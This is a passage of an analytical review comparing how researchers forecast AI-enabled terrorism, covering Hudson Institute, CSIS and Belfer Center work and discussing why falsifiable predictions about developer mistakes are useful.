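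Analysts have tried several ways around this lack of data. Broekaert and Clarke, in a paper for the Hudson Institute, start with a named group, Islamic State, and infer its likely use of AI from how it adopted earlier technologies. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* covers extremists more broadly and predicts that they will use AI opportunistically, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Both approaches are sensible for groups that change slowly but work less well for a new group or a sudden improvement in what a model can do. Broekaert and Clarke warn about rare, unexpected events and open-source models.

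*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) examines how an increase in conflicts other than those between great powers would affect catastrophic terrorism. Like SaferAI, it separates the rate of attempts, the chance of success and the severity, but it describes changes with phrases such as "likely or probable" instead of numbers. It concludes that expected harm would probably rise, with particularly great uncertainty about biological attacks. The phrases avoid false precision, but readers can't add them up to compare one kind of attacker with another.

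The Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* in October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it could have happened. Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Juelich and their co-authors ask which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. They finish with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may happen.

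Starting with developers' mistakes is helpful because developers can correct their own choices but have little control over who becomes a terrorist. A missing safeguard might also help several kinds of attacker, so a developer can add it without knowing which kind will come first.

Making the predictions falsifiable improves on most attacker profiles. A phrase like "moderately resourced actor" fits so many people that hardly any attack could prove it wrong. A falsifiable prediction rules out some attacks, so readers can later check whether the analysts were right.

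That check could be a long way off, and it depends on investigators finding out how the attacker used AI and publishing what they learn. All nine predictions also concern the same event, so one surprising fact about the attacker could make several of them fail together. Even if all nine were correct, that would show only that the analysts had understood the first attack, and the next attacker might be quite different.
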